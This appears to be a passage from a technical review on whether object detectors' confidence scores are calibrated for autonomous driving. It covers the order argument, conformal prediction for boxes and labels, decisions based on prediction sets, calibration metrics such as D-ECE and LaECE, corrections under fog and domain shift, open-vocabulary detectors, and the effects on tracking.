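Correct order is a weaker requirement than true probabilities, but real detectors don't always meet it. The order goes wrong when the same score corresponds to different chances of being correct for different groups of objects. Suppose small boxes scored at 0.5 are correct 80% of the time, while large boxes scored at 0.6 are correct only 40% of the time. The large boxes rank first, and any single threshold that accepts the small ones also accepts the large ones. Retuning can't fix this unless the controller has a separate threshold for each size.

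Gilg and colleagues looked for this bias in detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object. They grouped the detections of each class by box size, then replaced each score with the precision the group had achieved at that score. They first used plain histogram binning, which gives every detection in a range of scores the same corrected score. This lowered the mAP of a detector called CenterNet from 40.1 to 35.7, because it tied detections that had been in a useful order. When they interpolated between bins and put equal numbers of detections in each, the mAP rose to 40.4.

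They then tested nine detectors on COCO's separate benchmark images. A small version of CenterNet gained the most, 0.6 points of mAP, from 29.7 to 30.3. DETR gained 0.4. The strongest detector, YOLOv5X, gained nothing, and neither did the two detectors that propose regions before classifying them. The bias is real, but on this evidence it lowers mAP only slightly, and mostly in weaker models. All nine detectors date from 2021 or earlier.

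This result partly supports both sides. The scores were wrong in different ways for detections of different sizes, which put detections in the wrong order. But Gilg and colleagues fitted the correction for this test on the training images, where a detector performs better than it will on new ones, and they warn that the corrected scores are not well calibrated. The correction still raised mAP, because a better order is enough to raise it.

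### Where retuning fails

As the previous section showed, the controller needs a new threshold when the costs change, and finding one for every ratio of costs amounts to calibrating the detector. If the scores are in the right order, relying on that order alone saves only the work of calibrating at thresholds the car never uses.

Combining sources is a more serious problem, because a change that preserves the order of one source's scores can still reverse the order of the combined results. Suppose there are two objects, with even prior odds and independent sensors. For the first, the camera reports 0.95 and the radar 0.3, which combine to 0.89. For the second, they report 0.6 and 0.7, which combine to 0.78. A defence then softens the camera's scores by taking the square root of the odds, so 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. The combined probabilities become 0.65 for the first object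 and 0.74 for the second. No threshold on the combined probability can restore the old order. The engineers would have to undo the change before fusion, so they would need to know what it was.

Gilg and colleagues found a related effect when they ran one detector on five rescaled copies of each image and merged the results. Correcting each copy's scores before merging raised mAP by 0.48 points, compared with 0.13 points when they corrected the scores after merging.

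Domain shift is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a calibration fitted in clear weather may be wrong in fog, just as a threshold tuned in clear weather may be. True probabilities do have an advantage when a class becomes rarer but its members look the same. The controller can then correct each probability by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, which it can't do with a score that only ranks the boxes. For example, if pedestrians fall from half of the boxes to a tenth, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.10.

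The invariance proof also assumes that the distortion is strictly increasing across all detections, but a change that preserves labels may not be. Even temperature scaling can reorder boxes when there are more than two classes. Suppose one box has probabilities of 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.39 for "cyclist" and 0.01 for "background", and another has 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. At a temperature of 2, their pedestrian scores become 0.52 and 0.47, so the first box now ranks above the second, though both keep their labels. Rounding can also break the assumption. If a defence reports both 0.06 and 0.14 as 0.1, a controller with an action threshold of 0.10 can't separate them, wherever it sets its limit on the reported score.

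Some designers of defences go further than the order argument. The ADS-C paper, for example, says that honest users read only the label. That may be true of someone who wants to identify a bird in a photograph, but a car may have to brake for a possible pedestrian even when the top label is "background".

### Bounds from held-out errors

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a set or interval that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It doesn't assume that the model's scores are probabilities. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to driving images. For a bounding box, it works as follows.

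1. Engineers run the trained detector on labelled images that it didn't see in training, and match its boxes to the real objects.
2. For each matched box, they measure how far an edge, say the left one, lies from the true edge. This error is the conformal score, which has nothing to do with the confidence score.
3. They choose an allowed failure rate $\alpha$ and sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest. The margin $\hat q$ is the error at place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
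4. In use, they report the predicted edge plus or minus $\hat q$.

With 99 held-out boxes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, the system moves the left edge outwards by 12 pixels. If the new box resembles the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the margin.

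If any of a box's four edges fails, part of the object lies outside the box. To guarantee that the box contains the whole object at least 90% of the time, the usual method allows each edge to fail at most 2.5% of the time. The guarantee holds however the four errors depend on each other, but the box is often larger than necessary.

For the class, the method builds a set of labels. One version adds up the class probabilities from the highest down to and including the true class, and uses the total as the conformal score. If the held-out data give a limit of 0.9, the earlier pedestrian, with 0.84 for "pedestrian", 0.11 for "cyclist" and 0.04 for "background", gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. A simpler version includes every class whose probability reaches a limit fitted on the held-out data.

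As in the order argument, the simpler version gives the same label sets if a defence applies the same strictly increasing change to every score, because the fitted limit moves with the scores. Even if a distortion scrambles the order, the coverage guarantee holds as long as the held-out scores go through the same distortion. The sets would then tend to grow, because the scores would carry less information about the class.

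### Results on images

Ries and colleagues tested the method on three driving datasets, KITTI, BDD and CODA. They allowed each edge a failure rate of 10%, which guarantees only that at least 60% of the enlarged boxes contain the whole object. The measured share was between 69% and 75%. They also tried scaling each margin by the detector's estimate of the edge's uncertainty, so that easy objects got smaller margins. On KITTI, this raised the average IOU between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80%, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%.

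On KITTI they also built label sets with a target failure rate of 1%, which contained the true class 99.85% of the time and averaged 1.77 labels. They left the other two datasets out of this test because the classifier was less certain on them, which would have made the label sets, and therefore the boxes, too large.

The coverage figures don't include missed objects, because an object without a detection has no box to enlarge. To address this, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use held-out images to lower the detector's confidence cut-off until it keeps enough boxes, then fit the margins and label sets to those boxes. In a test of DETR on COCO, with 2,500 images for fitting and 2,500 for testing, the measured errors were at or close to their targets.

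Whether the results were useful depended heavily on how the method paired predictions with real objects before measuring the errors. The table shows the best results for each way of pairing, with a target of at most 10% error for position and class together. The stretch is the average factor by which the method enlarged a box's sides.

| Pairing in Andéol and colleagues' test | Stretch | Labels per box |
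|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| By a generalised overlap measure | 29.1 | 46.8 |

A controller needs both a tight box and a short list of labels, so the mixture is the most relevant row. Its list is long, at nearly nine labels per box. The smallest stretch comes with a weaker guarantee, that the box covers most of the object's area on average. When the guarantee was for the whole object, the best stretch was 1.58. At a looser target of 20% error, one setting averaged 0.67 labels per box, so some boxes had no label.

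Detectors can also use conformal margins internally. *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for use on board spacecraft, adjusts each edge of a proposed box separately before a second network classifies the contents. Some adjustments can be negative, which corrects a detector that places its boxes too far to one side.

### Acting on a set

The strongest theoretical case for prediction sets depends on the controller's goal. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) accept that calibrated probabilities suit a decision-maker who wants the best average result, but prove that prediction sets suit one who wants the best result it can guarantee with probability $1-\alpha$. Such a decision-maker should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad.

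With a loss of 1 for needless braking and 9 for a miss, the set {pedestrian, background} gives a worst loss of 9 for driving on and 1 for braking, so the car brakes. If the set is {background}, the worst loss is 0 for driving on and 1 for braking, so the car drives on. The car brakes whenever "pedestrian" is in the set, and it would do the same if a miss were 99 times as bad as needless braking.

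That insensitivity is a weakness for a car, because the set can leave out a rare outcome that is also the worst one. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore ask what a decision-maker should do with a set if it cares about expected loss. For an action $a$, let $\ell^{\text{in}}(a)$ be the largest loss inside the set and $\ell^{\text{out}}(a)$ the largest loss outside it. The worst expected loss that is consistent with the coverage guarantee is

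$$L(a) = \ell^{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha\,\max\bigl(\ell^{\text{out}}(a) - \ell^{\text{in}}(a),\,0\bigr).$$

Suppose the set is {background}, $\alpha = 0.05$, and a miss is 9 times as bad as needless braking. The worst expected loss is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for driving on and 1 for braking, so the car drives on. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the loss for driving on rises to 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 and the car brakes. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it would then brake whatever the set contained, so at this ratio the set is useless unless $\alpha$ is below about 1%. Wang and Dobriban report that their method made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives in medical and other safety-critical tasks, especially when the loss from errors outside the set was high.

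Their formula assumes that the set is reliable for each individual input, which they acknowledge is generally impossible to guarantee. A set is also a coarser input than a probability, as the formula shows. The controller receives only an upper bound of 5% on the chance of a pedestrian, so it has to treat 4% and 0.01% alike. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that sets, unlike point predictions, give a decision-maker no quantitative assessment of risk.

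### Intervals for an emergency brake

An interval around a probability keeps more of that information. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) use such intervals in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* to calculate how likely a car with automatic emergency braking is to stop in time. Their intervals are around the chance that the detector reports an obstacle at a given distance, whereas the confidence score concerns whether a reported object is real.

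The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins. In each bin, it counts how often the detector found the obstacle and computes a confidence interval for the detection rate. It then widens the interval, because the detector may do better at the near end of a bin than at the far end. It estimates how much the rate changes within the bin using a logistic regression, a smooth curve fitted to all the data.

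Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all 100 frames of one bin. The simple estimate of the detection rate is 100%, but a 95% interval runs from 96.4% to 100%. If there are 20 bins and the engineers want 95% confidence that all 20 intervals hold at once, each interval must widen to 93.5% to 100%. If the fitted curve also changes by 3 percentage points across the bin, the lower end drops to 90.5%.

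A program called a model checker combines these intervals with a model of the car and its brakes to find the lowest and highest chance of avoiding a collision. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true chance lies in this range with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the third step widens each interval by at least as much as the true detection rate varies within the bin.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the detector YOLO11. To fit the model they collected 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. The comparison covered four ways of modelling the detector:

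- Simple estimates of the detection rates, without intervals, gave a safety range that never contained the true value, whatever the width of the bins.
- Confidence intervals without the widening step worked only for narrow bins.
- Intervals from the logistic regression alone failed for narrow bins.
- The full method contained the true value at every bin width.

In a second test, the researchers replaced YOLO11 with a simulated detector whose detection rate followed a logistic curve exactly. The logistic regression then did almost as well as knowing the true rates. It had failed in CARLA because YOLO11's rates didn't follow that curve. The full method's range again contained the true value at every bin width, but it was very wide when the bins were wide.

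This is good evidence that point estimates can mislead someone checking a braking system, but it doesn't show that a car brakes better when its controller receives intervals. The controller in these tests received only "detected" or "not detected" and based its braking on distance and speed, while the people analysing it beforehand used the intervals.

Such an analysis is still valuable for certification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges. It points out that, unlike conventional software, a learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than instructions. A safety case for a detector therefore has to include statistical claims. These could come from a conformal guarantee, a bound on the chance of a crash,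 or evidence that the scores are calibrated.

### The limits of a guarantee

Coverage is an average over all cases. If one pedestrian in ten is distant, a box margin with 90% coverage could contain 98% of nearby pedestrians and only 18% of distant ones. Andéol and colleagues stress that their guarantee doesn't hold for each image, and that no method can provide such a guarantee without further assumptions. Engineers can fit separate margins for each class, but Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 held-out examples per class, which their datasets didn't reach for rarer classes. Calibration is also an average, but it has to hold separately at each score.

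The held-out data must also resemble the data in use. Boursinos and Koutsoukos's traffic-sign classifier used a conformal method but missed its error target on video. Ries and colleagues tested a BDD-trained detector on CODA, but they appear to have fitted the margins on CODA images too, so the coverage they measured doesn't show what happens when conditions change after the fitting. Enlarging the boxes rescued fewer badly placed detections on CODA than on the other two datasets.

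Andéol and colleagues' guarantee also places no limit on false alarms, meaning boxes that match no real object. It covers only real objects that the system misses or describes wrongly. To meet the strictest target for the number of boxes, DETR had to keep an average of 26 per image. With nearly nine labels per box under the mixed pairing, a car that brakes whenever "pedestrian" is among the possible labels would probably stop for many objects that aren't people.

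## Whether detectors' confidence scores are calibrated

In published tests of object detectors, raw confidence scores typically differ from the observed success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points. A simple correction fitted on labelled images removes most of this gap on similar images, but less of it in bad weather or a new city. These figures depend on how researchers measure the gap, because expected calibration error (ECE) is a measure for classifiers and can't be applied directly to detectors.

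### What counts as correct

A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real object by enough, so the measured calibration error depends on the overlap cut-off researchers choose. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, tested a Faster R-CNN detector on COCO. For the same detector and scores, the average calibration error was 19.2% when a correct box needed an intersection over union (IOU) of 0.6, and 32.5% when it needed 0.75. The figure for the looser cut-off is more relevant if a car should brake even for a pedestrian whose box fits badly.

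Missed objects have no score, so raising the confidence cut-off can make a detector look better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) varied the cut-off on four DETR-family detectors and found that calibration error was lowest when the cut-off was close to 1, where almost no detections remained. They propose object-level calibration error, which averages over real objects and counts each missed object as an error of 1. It was lowest at cut-offs of about 0.3 for some models and 0.5 for another, which makes it useful for choosing a cut-off. But it also penalises justified uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether detections scored 0.6 are correct 60% of the time.

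Large numbers of near-zero scores can hide calibration errors too. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania counted 86.4 detections per image from the ATSS detector on COCO, where the average image contains 7.3 objects. They then added fake one-pixel detections with a score of 0 to the output of two detectors. The fake detections could never be correct, so 0 was the right score for them, and the measured calibration error fell even though the original detections hadn't changed.

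Suppose a detector reports ten objects with a confidence of 0.9 and six are correct. Its calibration error is 0.3, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If it also returns 90 boxes with a score of 0, none of them correct, the average error drops to 0.03. Researchers usually avoid this by ignoring detections below a cut-off, often 0.3. But if a controller's action threshold is 0.10, that cut-off excludes the scores nearest the threshold from the test.

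Low scores from a DETR-type model are also hard to interpret. Park and colleagues found that these models give one box per object a meaningful score and push the scores of duplicates towards zero, even when the duplicates fit the object well. A box with a score of 0.05 may therefore surround a pedestrian who is certainly there. The usual measures count a duplicate as wrong, so its low score looks well calibrated. But a controller needs to know how likely it is that a pedestrian is there, whether or not this box is the best match.

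### D-ECE and its localisation-aware version

Küppers and colleagues defined D-ECE to deal with some of these problems. It has the same form as ECE, with precision in place of accuracy:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|I(n)|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(n) - \text{conf}(n)\bigr|,$$

where $D$ is the set of all detections and $I(n)$ is the set in bin $n$. The bins can separate detections by confidence alone, or also by the position, width and height of the box.

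The choice of bins can change the D-ECE. Suppose a detector reports 200 objects with confidence 0.7. Of the 100 near the centre of the image, 90 are real, and of the 100 near the edges, 50 are real. If all 200 share one bin, 140 are real, so precision is 0.7 and the D-ECE is zero. With separate bins for centre and edge, the gaps are $|0.9 - 0.7|$ and $|0.5 - 0.7|$, so the D-ECE is 0.2. The same happens if the two groups are large and small boxes.

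Finer bins need much more data. Küppers and colleagues used eight bins each for confidence and the two coordinates of the box's centre, or 512 in total. When they added width and height, they used five bins for each of the five variables, or 3,125 in total. They ignored bins with fewer than eight detections, and they warn against comparing D-ECE values that come from different numbers of bins.

D-ECE treats every box above the overlap cut-off as equally good. Oksuz and colleagues proposed the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), in which confidence should also reflect how well the box fits. For class $c$ it is

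$$\text{LaECE}^c = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|D_j^c|}{|D^c|}\,\Bigl|\bar p_j^{\,c} - \text{prec}^c(j) \times \overline{\text{IOU}}^{\,c}(j)\Bigr|,$$

where $\bar p_j^{\,c}$ is the average confidence in bin $j$ and $\overline{\text{IOU}}^{\,c}(j)$ is the average overlap of the correct boxes. The final figure is the average over all classes, so common classes don't dominate it.

If 80% of the detections in a bin are correct and the correct boxes have an average IOU of 0.75, the ideal score is 0.6 under LaECE and 0.8 under D-ECE. The D-ECE score is more useful to a controller that has to decide whether something is there, because a perfect LaECE score of 0.6 can mean a doubtful object or a badly placed box. YOLO's score has the same ambiguity.

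### Corrections from 2019 to 2023

The lidar detector in *Can We Trust You?* was overconfident at scores below 0.7 and underconfident above that. Its classification scores on KITTI had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.9%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 4.1%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.5%.

To fit an isotonic regression, engineers sort held-out detections by score and mark each one 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The method then finds the rising step function that lies closest to these marks. Wherever a higher score goes with a lower success rate, it merges the neighbours and gives them their average. Suppose six detections have these scores and outcomes:

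| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The success at 0.4 comes before two failures, so the method merges the three and gives each a corrected score of 1/3. The software then looks up each new score in the step function. Six detections are far too few, as the corrected scores of 0 and 1 show, but with thousands, each step is based on many outcomes. The correction never reverses the order of two scores, though it can make them equal.

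With only two classes, "object" and "background", temperature scaling can only move all object scores away from 0.5 or all of them towards it. Moving them away was right for this detector's scores below 0.5 and above 0.7, but the scores in between needed to be lowered, which isotonic regression could do. However, temperature scaling needs less data. Both methods worked well with 1% of the held-out data, but with 0.4%, isotonic regression became much worse while temperature scaling still worked well.

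Küppers and colleagues then showed that correcting by confidence alone can leave large errors for particular kinds of box. They tested three detectors on COCO, and the errors of one, R-FCN, grew towards the edges of the image. Lane describes this as a general pattern in detectors. The pattern matters for driving because a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears at the edge of the frame.

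Box size had an even larger effect on SSD, another of the three. After histogram binning, SSD's D-ECE was only 1.3% when measured by confidence alone. With extra bins for width and height, the error was 10.7%, hardly better than the 11.4% before the correction. A correction that also used the box's width and height lowered it to 4.7%. Part of that remaining error may be noise from small bins, but after the first correction SSD looked almost perfectly calibrated even though its confidence scores were still badly wrong for some box sizes.

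Other researchers tried to improve detectors' scores during training. BPC and MCCL, both from 2023, each add a term to the training loss. BPC's term is meant to bring confidence closer to precision, while MCCL's covers the confidence for several classes and the position of the box. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cal-DETR* for correction during training because temperature scaling needs held-out data, which many real applications lack.

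A DETR-type model refines its answer over several layers, and Cal-DETR treats the model as uncertain about a class if the logit for that class varies a lot from layer to layer. It multiplies the final logit by $1 - \tanh(u)$, where $u$ is the variance of the logit across layers. With a variance of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 1.08 and the score falls from 0.88 to 0.75. The scaling also raises low scores. With the same variance, a logit of −2 becomes −1.08 and the score rises from 0.12 to 0.25. Because the scaling is applied during training, the network can adapt to it.

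Cal-DETR also blends the logits of each detected object with the average over all detected objects in the image, and softens the training labels to match. This makes the network less likely to give extreme scores. Munir and colleagues report better calibration than earlier training methods, with equal or better accuracy.

### A simple correction beats special training

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found four problems with the tests that had favoured the training methods:

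- The tests measured accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring detections per image but calibration only on those scoring above 0.3. Cal-DETR was the best method at exactly that cut-off, while temperature scaling beat it at every other one.
- D-ECE ignores how well a box fits once it passes the overlap cut-off.
- Researchers had fitted the competing corrections on the wrong data. For detectors trained on COCO, they used images from another collection, Objects365. Isotonic regression fitted that way raised the D-ECE from 12.8% to 14.2%. Fitted on held-out COCO images, it lowered it to 1.3%.
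- Some of the detectors had too little training. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8% against 8.4% for Cal-DETR. After longer training on larger images, the figures were 2.9% and 4.0%, so the ordinary detector was now the better calibrated one.

They compared the methods again on COCO, using Deformable DETR and a cut-off of 0.3 for all of them. Platt scaling, which appears in the table, is like temperature scaling but also adds a constant to the logit.

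| Method in Kuzucu and colleagues' test | D-ECE (%) | LaECE (%) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

Isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR by 7.4 points of D-ECE, and Platt scaling did slightly better still. Both work with any detector and take little compute to fit. The comparison favours them in one respect, because they use labelled held-out images from the same collection as the test set, which Cal-DETR doesn't need. But a carmaker would have such images anyway, so I think the comparison is fair for driving.

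The table also shows that no correction is best for every purpose. Fitting for D-ECE increased the LaECE, and fitting for LaECE left most of the D-ECE. Engineers therefore have to decide what the controller will use the score for before they fit a correction.

Kuzucu and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, $\text{LaECE}_0$, in which a score should equal the expected overlap with a real object, even for boxes that fit badly. Correcting the scores with isotonic regression reduced the errors of 14 detectors on this measure from between 10.6% and 34.4% to between 6.7% and 8.9%, with almost no change in accuracy. On LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare, the correction lowered a standard detector's error only from 25.2% to 17.1%.

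UP-DETR had the largest error of the 14 before correction and was overconfident. The training loss may be part of the reason. In DETR's loss, mistakes on background boxes count for less, typically a tenth as much. Park and colleagues show that if a box has probability $P$ of being the match for a real object, the score that minimises the loss is

$$p^* = \frac{P}{P + w\,(1-P)},$$

where $w$ is the weight on background. With $w = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, this gives a score of 0.91. A model that learned this loss perfectly would be overconfident, much as YOLO's weighting leads to 0.67 instead of 0.5.

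A well-calibrated detector can still miss many objects. Co-DETR had the lowest calibration error after correction, but it found only 77.3% of the objects at the cut-offs that Kuzucu and colleagues chose.

### Fog, corrupted images and new cities

Fitting a correction on one set of images and testing it on another shows how much of its benefit remains under domain shift. Kuzucu and colleagues did this with Deformable DETR. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) did it with two 3D detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar, and counted a detection as correct if its centre was close enough to the real object's centre. In the table, engineers would have fitted every correction on ordinary images, before the shift.

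| Detector | Test data | Measure | Uncorrected (%) | After isotonic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes | LaECE₀ | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes with fog | LaECE₀ | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Deformable DETR | Cityscapes, corrupted images | LaECE₀ | 21.4 | 16.4 |
| Deformable DETR | COCO | LaECE₀ | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Deformable DETR | Objects365, after fitting on COCO | LaECE₀ | 16.4 | 17.2 |
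| Camera detector | nuScenes | D-ECE | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Camera detector | nuScenes, corrupted data | D-ECE | 13.0 | 7.4 |
| Camera detector | Singapore, after fitting in Boston | D-ECE | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Lidar detector | nuScenes | D-ECE | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Lidar detector | nuScenes, corrupted data | D-ECE | 22.5 | 7.1 |

In the driving tests, the correction always helped, but the remaining error was usually much larger than on ordinary data. Fog was the exception, with an error of 10.0%, compared with 9.0% on ordinary data. The fog was added artificially to clear photographs of the same streets, so real fog could increase the error more. The figures for corrupted data are averages over many kinds of corruption, with no separate result for night driving.

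In fog, the detector's error rose from 56.8% to 69.5% on a measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that recalibration can repair confidence while accuracy still falls. A controller would then receive calibrated scores, but for fewer of the pedestrians present.

The correction failed on Objects365, which contains everyday photographs from a different source. Oksuz and colleagues had found something similar with four detectors trained on COCO. Their LaECE on Objects365 ranged from 15.7% to 43.3% before isotonic regression and from 15.9% to 17.2% after it. The correction reduced the largest errors but did not help detectors that started near 16%. When two other detectors were moved from one set of driving images to another, it lowered their errors from 26.5% to 10.2% and from 16.8% to 9.7%.

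Recalibrating a detector for new conditions can work better with a few labels from those conditions than with many from the original ones. *Can We Trust You?* moved a lidar detector from KITTI to nuScenes, which has different locations, weather and sensors. ECE then averaged 21.8% across the classification score and the estimates of position and size. Isotonic regression lowered it to 12.0% when fitted on KITTI and to 3.0% when fitted on 1% of the nuScenes data. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that recalibration is difficult without any labels from the new conditions.

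Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by adjusting the correction for each object. They model the internal features that the detector produces for correctly detected objects in training. In use, the software checks how typical each new object's features are and changes the correction accordingly. In Singapore, this lowered the camera detector's D-ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%. On corrupted data, it fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%.

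A separate correction for each class made a much larger difference. On corrupted data, the camera detector's D-ECE was 13.0% without correction, 12.0% with one isotonic regression for all classes, and 7.4% with one per class. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under corruption, ordinary corrections leave calibration error close to that of the uncalibrated model, but their figures support this only for the camera detector with a shared correction.

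### Detectors that take a text description

Newer open-vocabulary detectors find whatever a text prompt describes, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Kuzucu and colleagues tested two of them, GLIP and Grounding DINO, on COCO's 80 classes. Isotonic regression reduced the detectors' $\text{LaECE}_0$ from 13.0% and 13.8% to 7.7%, about the same as for ordinary detectors, which suggests that these models are no harder to calibrate when the list of prompts is fixed and labelled images are available.

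The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, kept the image and object the same but made the prompt more general, for example by changing "a dog" to "an object". Grounding DINO's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.19. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), a study of plant detection, notes that the same object can score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. A correction fitted for one prompt can't also be right for the other, so engineers would have to refit it whenever they changed the wording.

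Calibration also varies with object size. With a fixed style of prompt, Grounding DINO's average score was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones, and OWL-ViT and YOLO-World also gave small objects lower scores. This difference alone doesn't prove miscalibration, since large objects may be easier to detect, but Soon and Hsieh also compared the scores with the success rates. The scores were too low by an average of 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. A user would have to set the cut-off at 0.13 to find half of the small objects, and at 0.48 to find half of the large ones.

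The ECE for small objects was only 10.2%, even though the average gap was 38 points. This is probably because ECE weights each bin by its number of detections, and most detections have low scores, where the gap is small. If so, this is a real example of low-scoring detections hiding a large error.

Soon and Hsieh suggest a correction that needs no labels and raises the scores of small objects until the logarithms of their scores vary as much as those of large objects. This cut the ECE for small objects to 4.7% and put more of them among the top ten detections. It also promoted more false detections, and overall average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.476. In *ProCal*, Hong, Kim and Lee (2026) adjust each score by how much the region looks like a whole object and how much it looks like background. They aim to improve the ranking, which doesn't by itself make the scores true probabilities.

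Users of these models often tune a cut-off. *From Pixels to Concepts*, a 2026 benchmark, uses cut-offs of 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World, chosen by trying a range of values on labelled images. Such low values make sense if the scores are far too low, but they don't show what probability a score of 0.2 corresponds to.

General vision-language models can also state their confidence in words when asked whether an object is in a picture. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) finds this stated confidence poorly calibrated. Training the models on images with deliberately degraded objects improved calibration substantially, but the paper still calls the problem unsolved.

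None of these kinds of detector reports how likely a stretch of road is to be empty, which a planner often needs to know. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to estimate this from the scores of Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. For test regions of one size, the ECE was 99% before correction and 0.2% after Platt scaling. The same correction left the error at about its uncorrected level for regions of other sizes.

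As of late 2026, engineers can bring the average D-ECE of a detector with fixed classes down to between 1% and 3%, if they have labelled data from the conditions in which it will work. In new conditions, they should expect about 4% to 7% for a driving detector, and they can't rule out a much higher error. For open-vocabulary detectors, no comparable figure holds across prompts. All these results come from research models and public datasets, so they may not match the detectors in production cars.

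### A test for one detector and one controller

An average error of 3% may be harmless or dangerous, depending on where the errors are. To find out, engineers would have to record the detections that actually reach the controller's decision, check which ones are real, and group them by score, class, position, size and driving conditions. For each group $g$, let $w_g$ be its share of the decisions, $s_g$ its score and $p_g$ the share of its detections that are real. With an action threshold $t$, the average extra loss from trusting the scores is

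$$(C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}) \sum_{g \in W} w_g\,|p_g - t|,$$

where $W$ contains the groups whose score and true frequency lie on opposite sides of $t$.

The earlier losses of 1 and 9 give a threshold of 0.10. Suppose 20% of decisions involve large boxes with a score of 0.95, of which 80% are real. This adds 3 points to the D-ECE but no extra loss, because the car should brake whether the probability is 0.95 or 0.80. Suppose another 5% involve small boxes near the edge of the image with a score of 0.06, of which 20% are real. This adds only 0.7 points to the D-ECE, but the car drives on each time when it should brake. Driving on adds an expected loss of 1 for each of these decisions, or 0.05 averaged over all decisions.

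The closer the true frequency is to the threshold, the more data engineers need to show which side it is on. About 60 independent encounters are enough to show that a frequency of 20% is above a threshold of 10%, but a frequency of 13% takes about 480. Sixty frames of the same pedestrian don't count as 60 independent encounters. If the threshold changes with speed or traffic, engineers have to repeat the calculation for each threshold the car uses.

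Engineers also need a separate count of real objects in the car's path that never reached the controller, because better-calibrated scores don't by themselves guarantee a given miss rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes the same point about fire alarms. A detector is calibrated well enough for a controller if the extra loss stays below a limit that engineers set in advance, in all conditions the car may drive in. Whether the detector is safe to use also depends on its miss rate.

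## Whether calibration changes tracking, planning and braking

Calibrating a detector's scores changes what a tracker reports. In one test on driving videos, it halved the number of false tracks but left more real objects untracked. There is less evidence for planning and braking. Planner studies have varied the confidence cut-off or the stated uncertainty of a forecast, and recent closed-loop tests have varied other parts of the system, but neither group has varied the detector's calibration.

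### How a tracker uses scores and box uncertainty

A tracker has to decide when to start a track, which new detection belongs to it and when to drop it. Many trackers use the detector's confidence score only by comparing it with fixed thresholds. ByteTrack, a popular one, first matches high-scoring detections to existing tracks, then tries to match the low-scoring ones to the remaining tracks. *BASE* (Larsen, Rolfsjord and colleagues, 2023) notes that such trackers typically accept a new object after a fixed number of detections, however confident those were.

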